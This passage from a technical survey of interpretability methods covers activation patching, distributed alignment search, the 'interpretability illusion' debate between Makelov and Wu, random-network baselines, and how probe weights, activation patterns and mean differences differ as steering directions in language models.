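Harding points out that ordinary patching does not provide the test either. It inserts the model's state from another sentence, and the researcher has to assume that the model represented that sentence correctly. The experiment shows what would happen if the model had processed the other sentence at that point, which may differ from what would happen if it had represented the original sentence correctly.

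*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but leaves out the third, misrepresentation. It argues that representing a property correctly does not by itself explain success, and that misrepresenting it does not by itself explain failure, so a test for whether something is a representation should not include misrepresentation. This objection is to the definition, so the experiment would still be a good way to check an explanation of a particular mistake.

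### Learning which part of the state to swap

Patching requires choosing which part of the network's state to replace, and a single neuron is often the wrong choice because networks spread properties across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to patch. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm, with named variables, that the network might be following. DAS then looks for a part of the state that behaves like one of those variables.

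The swap itself has three steps. DAS rotates the base and source states into new coordinates, copies some of the source's coordinates into the base, and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

Here R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates being copied and zeros for the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form and allows R to be any invertible matrix.

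A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two numbers in the state add up to more than 1.8. We want to know whether it stores the first input separately from the second. If it does, taking the first input from the source (1, 1) and putting it into a run on the base (0, 1) should change the output from false to true.

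| | State | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run, inputs (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| Source run, inputs (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |
| Base with the source's first number | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the first neuron fails, and a researcher who stopped there would reject a true hypothesis. Rotating both states back by 20 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives a state that makes the network answer "true".

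Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so DAS finds it by gradient descent. The network's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only R so that patched runs give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means that every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, uses a version that learns this number along with the rotation.

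Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, DAS found coordinates for those two intermediate results with an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.73 for the best swaps of whole neurons and about 0.5 for guessing. An alternative algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored 0.52, so DAS could not make every hypothesis fit. These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the data on which DAS learned the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

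Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They tested a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found 256 coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 1.00. But within those coordinates, they found one part that encoded the first word and another that encoded the second, with an IIA of 0.98. The coordinates therefore stored the two words rather than a judgement about them. Swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the judgement, so the first test could not distinguish them. The same check on the matching network found no such parts (IIA of 0.51).

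They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the matching task. It failed on small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because DAS then had many random mechanisms to search through. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size. Later sections cover other problems with learned patches, including effects that pass through normally dormant pathways or exceed those of swapping the whole state.

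### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Researchers can run a patching experiment in either direction. Suppose a model gives the right answer on a clean prompt and a wrong answer on a corrupted one. Noising copies a state from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the answer becomes wrong, the model needed the original state. Denoising copies a state from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, that state was enough to restore it.

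Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments can give different answers. They show why with two circuits in which components A and B feed a third, C. In one circuit C works only if both A and B do, and in the other it works if either does. The table shows which components each experiment would find if they were patched one at a time.

| | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
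| Noising | A, B and C | C only |
| Denoising | C only | A, B and C |

Restoring A alone has no effect if C needs both A and B, because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A alone has no effect if C needs only one of them, because B still works. Transformers contain both arrangements. Some have backup attention heads that take over when another head fails, which is a form of self-repair.

Another of their examples shows that "enough to restore" can be a weak claim. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its saved value from the clean run already includes the effects of the words and the head. Someone who ran only denoising might conclude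 that the neuron produces "Prize" on its own.

Barez and colleagues describe amnesic probing as a test of whether removing information affects behaviour, and patching along a probe's direction as a test of whether that information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Like noising, removal can miss a property that the model uses. If the model stores the property in two places and needs only one of them, removing either one alone won't change its behaviour, so the property will seem unused.

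### Visible reasoning that did no work

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared patterns that researchers had found by reading models' states with the results of intervening on those states. It examined latent reasoning models, which work through a problem without writing out the steps. Before answering, such a model repeatedly feeds its last state, called a latent thought, back in as its next input.

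Earlier researchers had decoded the thoughts of two such models, Coconut and CODI, and found what looked like reasoning. When Coconut had to find a route through a graph, its early thoughts spread probability over several next points, and later ones concentrated on points that led to the target. This resembles breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores many routes at once. When CODI did arithmetic, its thoughts decoded into intermediate results, as if it were using a scratchpad.

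Aswal and colleagues trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2, along with two controls. One control, the pause model, had the same training schedule as Coconut but used learned placeholder tokens instead of fed-back states. The other was a Coconut model with a partly shuffled training schedule. The pause model showed the same search pattern as Coconut, while the shuffled Coconut, which did feed its states back, showed the opposite pattern. In arithmetic, the pause model's thoughts decoded into correct intermediate results more often than CODI's. These patterns are therefore not specific to the mechanisms that the earlier researchers had credited.

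They then removed the thoughts altogether and let the models answer straight away. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Shuffled Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut did just as well without its thoughts on the graph task, where they had looked most like a search. A denoising experiment supported this result. The researchers ran each model on a prompt with a different answer and restored the thoughts from the original run. This recovered essentially none of the original output, while restoring the states at the prompt's own tokens recovered most of it. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI depended on their thoughts, and restoring all the thoughts together recovered more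 of the original output than restoring any other part of the input.

The shuffled Coconut is a real case in which removal and restoration appear to disagree. Removing its thoughts improved its arithmetic by eight points, yet restoring them pulled its output strongly back towards the original. The two results are compatible because denoising measures whether the thoughts influence the answer, not whether they make it more accurate. Here the thoughts strongly influenced the answers but, on balance, made them less accurate. The improvement did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy fell from 51.7 to 49.4 per cent.

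Aswal and colleagues also argue that a model can use its thoughts to a greater or lesser degree. They found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. On the graph task, setting those directions to zero did no harm, but multiplying them by large factors, up to 100, changed many answers. In Coconut and the pause model, it changed far more answers than multiplying random directions did. They take this as evidence that the thoughts have a weak influence even where the model can do without them. The result shows that the later layers can respond to these directions. It is less clear whether they do so in ordinary runs, since no ordinary run produces a state 100 times larger along them, and the researchers acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

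## The view that interventions can produce their own effects

Multiplying part of a state by 100 can obviously produce behaviour that a network never shows in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues argue that a much less extreme patch, built only from values the network computed, can have the same fault. They focus on patching along a single direction, as DAS does when it swaps only one coordinate.

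To patch along a direction v of length one, a researcher measures how far the source and base states extend along v and moves the base state by the difference:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The patch can change the output only if the two states differ along v and later layers respond to movement along v. Both conditions hold if the network stores a property along v and reads it from there. They can also hold if v is the sum of two unrelated directions, each of which meets only one condition. Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if nothing later in the network reads it, however much activations vary along it with the input, and dormant if later layers would respond to it but activations hardly vary along it on ordinary inputs.

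### A false pathway in three numbers

Their toy network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows the effect of patching from a source run with x = 1 into a base run with x = 0.

| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output |
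|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (½, ½, 0) | 1 |
| Whole state | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The source state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 1/√2 and the base state's is 0, so the patch adds (½, ½, 0). This raises the second number by half of the difference in the first, and the output weight doubles that increase. The output rises by exactly 1, as it does when the patch copies the third number, even though the third number is still 0.

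The match is exact for every pair of inputs, so IIA would be perfect for both directions. Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction moves the state furthest along the dormant one. A search for directions with strong effects could therefore easily find such a mixture.

### The same effect in GPT-2

A transformer's MLPs have plenty of room for these mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix compresses them to 768 before they join the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of what the MLP computed therefore have no effect on the residual stream. A property carried by the residual stream usually leaves traces in those dimensions. Other directions in the MLP would change that property in the residual stream if something moved the MLP's activations along them. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a false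 pathway in any MLP that lies between two components that pass a property through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

They tested this on sentences that first mention two people, say Mary and John, and end with words such as "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small should complete this example with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

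Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, trying to make the model choose the wrong one. Their main measure is the share of the model's logit preference for the right name that the patch removes. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They also split each direction into the part that the next step reads and the part it ignores. For the residual stream, the next step is three of the heads that pick the name.

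| Site | What the patch copies | Preference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Whole state | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP | Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP | Only the part read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP | Only the part ignored | 0 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream | Whole state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream | Only the part read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
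| Residual stream | Only the part ignored | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the toy network. Copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, yet copying one direction within it removes nearly half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappears without the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, because this part supplies the difference between the two sentences. Across many sentences, this part also clearly separates the two name orders, while the rest of the direction barely does.

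The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. It also lies close to the direction that the name-picking heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. (Its effect is larger than that of the whole state, which a later section examines.) So Makelov and colleagues still recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch, and checking the result by means other than its effect on the output.

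Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Patching 100 dimensions instead of one made the effect only slightly stronger. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction there with an even larger effect, so the effect evidently did not depend on what the MLP had learned.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall. ROME, an editing method, makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model completes, say, "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Other researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and the pattern helps explain why. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, interventions along a single direction closely reproduced ROME's edits, but they had almost no effect once the ignored part of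 the direction was removed. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

The MLP in GPT-2 may instead contain two directions that both carry the name order and normally cancel. This happens in the toy network, where patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the second number by ½, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by ½, and patching both leaves it at zero. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for GPT-2, but they think it unlikely that strong signals cancel almost perfectly in one MLP after another, especially as random weights give the same result. They also concede that rotating the axes of the toy network makes the false pathway look like the true one. Their argument therefore assumes that MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units, which a researcher should not mix freely.

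### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (The disagreement was friendly, and Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.) They apply the main check to the third number of the toy network, which both sides accept as the true pathway. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5, but using only the part that affects the output gives 1.8. The true pathway loses 80 per cent of its effect and so would fail the check.

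The figure of 80 per cent depends on whether we rescale the read part to length one, as the patching formula requires. If we do, the output is 5 again and the true pathway passes the check, but so does the false pathway, because the part of it that the output reads lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). Without the rescaling, the false pathway keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the true one. The objection holds either way, because the check cannot pick out the false pathway in this network. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix reads 768 dimensions rather than one and the check gave very different results at the two sites.

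Wu and colleagues argue that the states real inputs produce vary in many directions, which may include some that later layers ignore. A good description of what a network computes may therefore include an ignored part. They agree that the MLP effect will be common, but they regard it as a fact about how networks represent things. On their account, the toy network computes something like x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and either copy is a legitimate finding.

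They also dispute the experiments. The learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, whereas DAS had reached an IIA of around 85 per cent in their study of Alpaca. They say that DAS had found nothing in the MLP by the usual standard, so there was no illusion to explain. They add that a measure based on logits can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 per cent to 50.25, it removes half of the model's preference on this measure, but the probability has barely changed and the model still favours the right name.

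That example differs greatly from the disputed case, because GPT-2 typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Removing 46.7 per cent of the logit difference would reduce that ratio to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that several components usually share a signal, so three effects of this size combined would reliably change the answer.

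The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction fits an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact.

Wu and colleagues repeated the sentence experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP, so the measurements are not in doubt. They show that patching a direction can shift a model's output as predicted even when patching the whole component does not, so the shift alone does not establish that the model normally uses that direction. The reply also shows that a direction is not false just because the model ignores a large part of it, and that requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction.

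The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network can do whether or not it normally does it. Such evidence is useful for controlling or editing the model, but it does not show how GPT-2 completes the sentence when nobody intervenes. A high IIA would not show this either, since the false pathway in the toy network has a perfect IIA.

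### When any algorithm fits

DAS may only rotate the state before it swaps coordinates. The theory behind it, called causal abstraction, has no such restriction and allows any invertible function, or alignment map, from states to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if researchers use that freedom. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

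- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether two objects match. Because each state belongs to only one input, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the state, compute whether the objects match, and store the answer in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates hold everything else about the input.

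Swapping in the answer from another run can produce coordinates that describe an input whose objects differ, combined with the answer "match". No real input gives this combination, so the map can send it to any unused state, including one that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then perfect, but only because the map has performed the algorithm's computation.

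A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and began with the matching task on which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS. With rotations, IIA for the natural algorithm dropped in the third layer, which might suggest that the intermediate results were no longer there. With the non-linear map, IIA didn't drop. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

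The next experiments used the Pythia language models and the task with Mary and John. The hypothesised variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models. They also fitted the algorithm, though less well, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The model with 410 million parameters starts to manage the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. A linear map's score instead rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

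These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. They also fall short of it in one respect, because an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small to fit this algorithm. The maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences, so testing on new names is a safeguard.

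The theorem doesn't apply to DAS itself, because a rotation is far too simple to look up inputs and compute answers. But it implies that a high IIA is informative largely because DAS allows only rotations. Keeping that restriction means assuming that the network stores its variables linearly, which the experiment then cannot test, while dropping it leaves no principled limit on the map's complexity. The debate about probe size raised the same problem, and Pimentel, who argued in 2020 for the strongest available probe, is one of Sutter's co-authors. Sutter et al. advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the property is linear.

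### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was common at the time found brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness and an unusually easy remedy. A researcher can randomise a network's weights, rerun the entire analysis, and see whether it still finds something.

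They turn this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues used 100 copies to test probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers also carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

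The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can show. To examine how Pythia-160m represents places, Méloux and colleagues kept its token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe on the token vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better. Comparing the probe with guessing would have credited those layers with all the information already in the token vectors.

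The same comparison is informative for interventions. If every random Pythia model reaches an IIA of 100 per cent with a non-linear map, a trained model with the same score has a p-value of 1, so the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The MLP direction in GPT-2 would do badly in a test that randomised only that MLP, because Makelov and colleagues randomised it and found a stronger direction there. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks when they introduced it, but they treated this as a check on the method. Méloux and colleagues want every finding to include such a comparison.

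They call the test a "low bar" because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all pass it. Their example is a network that copies its input X, either 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating B leaves the output correct, which suggests that A alone determines the output. Ablating A suggests the same of B. The two explanations are equally small, so preferring the smallest one doesn't help to choose between them. Another intervention shows that both are incomplete. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if B alone determined it. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone, leaving the one that includes both units.

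## Whether the direction that reads a property is the one the model uses

A patch through a dormant pathway can make a network appear to use a direction that doesn't affect its output in ordinary runs. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If a probe decodes a property perfectly along some direction, but pushing the state along that direction doesn't change the output, they can wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property. This can happen even with a network whose state has only two numbers.

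Suppose the state is (s + n, n), where s is the property and n is unrelated noise. The network outputs the sum of the two entries, s + 2n, so the output depends on s. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives s exactly. The table starts from a run with s = 1 and n = 3.

| Operation | State | Output | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 7 | 1 |
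| Push along the probe's weights: add (2, −2) | (6, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| Ablate the probe's direction | (3.5, 3.5) | 7 | 0 |
| Raise s by 2: add (2, 0) | (6, 3) | 9 | 3 |
| Set s to zero: subtract (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |

Pushing along the probe's weights raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum stays at 7. Ablating the probe's direction makes the two numbers equal without changing their sum, so the probe reads zero on every input, but the output still depends on s. When s changes, only the first number changes, and the output changes with it.

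A researcher could call any of these the direction of s:

- The reading direction, (1, −1), contains the probe's weights.
- The pattern, (1, 0), is the direction in which the state moves when s changes.
- The response direction, (1, 1), is the direction in which a small push changes the output most.

A null result along the reading direction therefore doesn't prove that the property is unused. In the earlier network whose output was 3a, changing b gave the same null result because the network didn't use the property.

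### From probe weights to patterns

The probe gives a weight of −1 to a number that contains no information about s, because subtracting that number cancels the noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. In one example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier weights the two sensors equally. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might therefore cut in the wrong place.

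A linear classifier can even give its largest weight to an uninformative measurement. Haufe and colleagues simulated two classes that differ on average in the first measurement but not in the second. The first measurement alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second measurement twice as much weight as the first.

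Their remedy converts the weights w into a pattern a:

a = Σw / Var(w·h)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The divisor, the variance of the probe's reading, only sets the scale, so the pattern is proportional to Σw. If s and n in the two-number example are independent and each has a variance of 1, the two numbers have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1), or (1, 0), which is the direction in which s moves the state.

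Steering along the pattern imitates a change in the property if the property adds a fixed vector to the state and everything else varies independently of it. Under those conditions, a null result along the pattern is much better evidence that later layers don't use the property at that site than a null result along the probe's weights. But if most of the polite prompts in a dataset are also long, politeness and length are not independent, so the pattern for politeness will include some of the pattern for length, and steering along it will change both.

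### Probe weights and mean differences in language models

For a yes-or-no property, an easier way to find the pattern is to take the mean difference, which is the model's average state with the property minus its average state without it. Researchers often use this same difference for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that it lies exactly along the pattern for the Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier.

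For trained probes, the pattern and the mean difference also point in nearly the same direction, but the weights point in a different one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the three for 150 probes that predict whether a patch will succeed. The median cosine similarity between pattern and mean difference was 0.99 in both models tested, where 1 means the same direction. Between weights and pattern, it was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also depended more on the training questions. Each probe had five versions, trained on different subsets of the data. The median cosine similarity between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

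Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this difference matters for steering. They built a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ_W is the covariance within each class, Δμ is the difference between the class means, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far the direction ignores the covariance. If s takes two values in the two-number example and n still has a variance of 1, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1). This is close to the probe (1, −1) when λ is near zero and close to the pattern (1, 0) when λ is very large. A push of fixed length along this direction has no effect on the output when λ is zero, and its effect grows steadily as λ increases.

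A stronger push has larger effects of every kind on a language model, so one direction could seem to steer better than another only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the strength of each push so that all directions changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The same difference appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a similar family of directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and also reports that results improve steadily as the direction moves towards the pattern.

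For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the family had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger effect than the mean difference. This advantage depended on the layer, and it shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. The mean difference describes how the state varies with the property, but later layers may respond more strongly to another direction.

Weights and patterns also change differently when a model's states are rescaled. If we double the scale of the first number in the two-number example, the pattern doubles to (2, 0), but the probe's first weight must halve, to ½, to give the same reading. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used different rules to transfer weights and patterns between models, based on linear maps fitted to both models' states on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred mean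 differences kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

### What later layers respond to

In the two-number network, the response direction is (1, 1) on every input, because the output is a simple sum. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so the response direction changes with the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push v, they write the change in that probability as a product:

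change ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

J is a matrix of derivatives that turns the push into changes in the logits. The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σₚ and the correlation Corrₚ are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity, because it measures how much the push changes the relative scores of likely tokens, whichever tokens those are. Responsiveness, σₚ(r), depends only on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of 0.1, responsiveness is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, but at 0.001 it is only about 0.03. Changing only the prompt can therefore reduce the effect of the same push to a tenth. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. When it is negative, steering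 towards a concept suppresses it.

One study tested 50 concepts in four models. Steering had 84 per cent less effect when capacity was low and 95 per cent less when responsiveness was low. Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions. Mean differences had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38 per cent more.

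The best direction for promoting a concept also varied between prompts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from one prompt and used on another had at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the second prompt's own best direction. The effect of a push depends on the token where it is applied, too. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones. But a push towards green is better aligned at the word "green" than at the last token (0.88 against 0.14), and its estimated effect on the answer is 3.2 times larger.

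Shafran and Geva used capacity to build probes they call causal. For each concept and layer, they averaged the model's sensitivity over many prompts and found the directions with the most capacity. They then trained a linear probe, projecting its weights back onto those directions after every training step. This prevented the probe from using numbers that help with detection but have little influence on the output.

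Causal and ordinary probes were each used to steer text from neutral openings, and a language model scored how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. With 128 directions allowed, causal probes had a higher median steering score than ordinary probes, by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. A probe can therefore be kept from using most causally weak directions and still detect the concept nearly as well. However, causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which needs no derivatives.

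Better steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Restricting a probe to what affects the output removes disconnected directions, but it can keep ones that are inactive in ordinary runs. In the three-number network with a false pathway, the state was (x, 0, x) and the output was twice the second number plus the third. A restricted probe would have weights proportional to (0, 2, 1). It would read x perfectly and steer the output well, but most of its effect would pass through the second number, which is always zero in ordinary runs.

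### Readable from step 1,000

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a readable direction becomes useful for steering. The study tested six sizes of Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints each, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks contrasted answer formats, and some included distracting cues.

Xun trained a linear probe on the residual stream, then added a unit vector in the direction of the probe's weights at the same site. Xun measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing logit, and compared the change with those from random vectors of the same length to judge whether it was unusual.

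The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards, but in 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 effects would pass the threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of a real effect. Xun concludes that properties become readable long before they become causal, and that the later layers make less and less use of what the probe reads.

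One reason for caution is that the edits may have been too small to show an effect. In the largest model, the typical size of the state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so an edit of length one was about 26 times that size at first and less than half of it at the end. No edit along a probe's direction moved the answer gap by more than 0.016 logits, but random edits typically moved it by only 0.033 in the largest model, so edits of this size hardly affected the answer in any direction. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which makes it less likely that the edits were simply too weak. The evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction would be stronger if an edit along another direction, at the same site and strength, had changed the answer, because this would show that the test could detect an effect.

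The claim that later layers use the property less and less rests on a ratio. Xun divides the effect of the edit by the typical size of the component and gets at most 0.11 per cent at the end of training in the three largest models. But the edit always has length one, while the component grows up to 57-fold, so the ratio would fall even if the model's response to the edit stayed the same.

Xun also edited only one site per experiment, chosen because the probe worked well there. The model might carry the same information at other positions, or later layers might compensate for the edit (self-repair). Using a single site made the 48 combinations easier to compare, but these experiments cannot show what would happen if the property changed everywhere at once.

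The choice of direction limits the conclusion most. Xun defends steering along the probe's weights as the most direct way to push the state in the direction the probe reads. This is the shortest edit that raises the probe's reading by a given amount. But in the two-number network, a push along (1, −1) is also the shortest such edit, and it has no effect on an output that depends on s. Repeating the experiment with mean differences would show how much of the null result comes from using probe weights.

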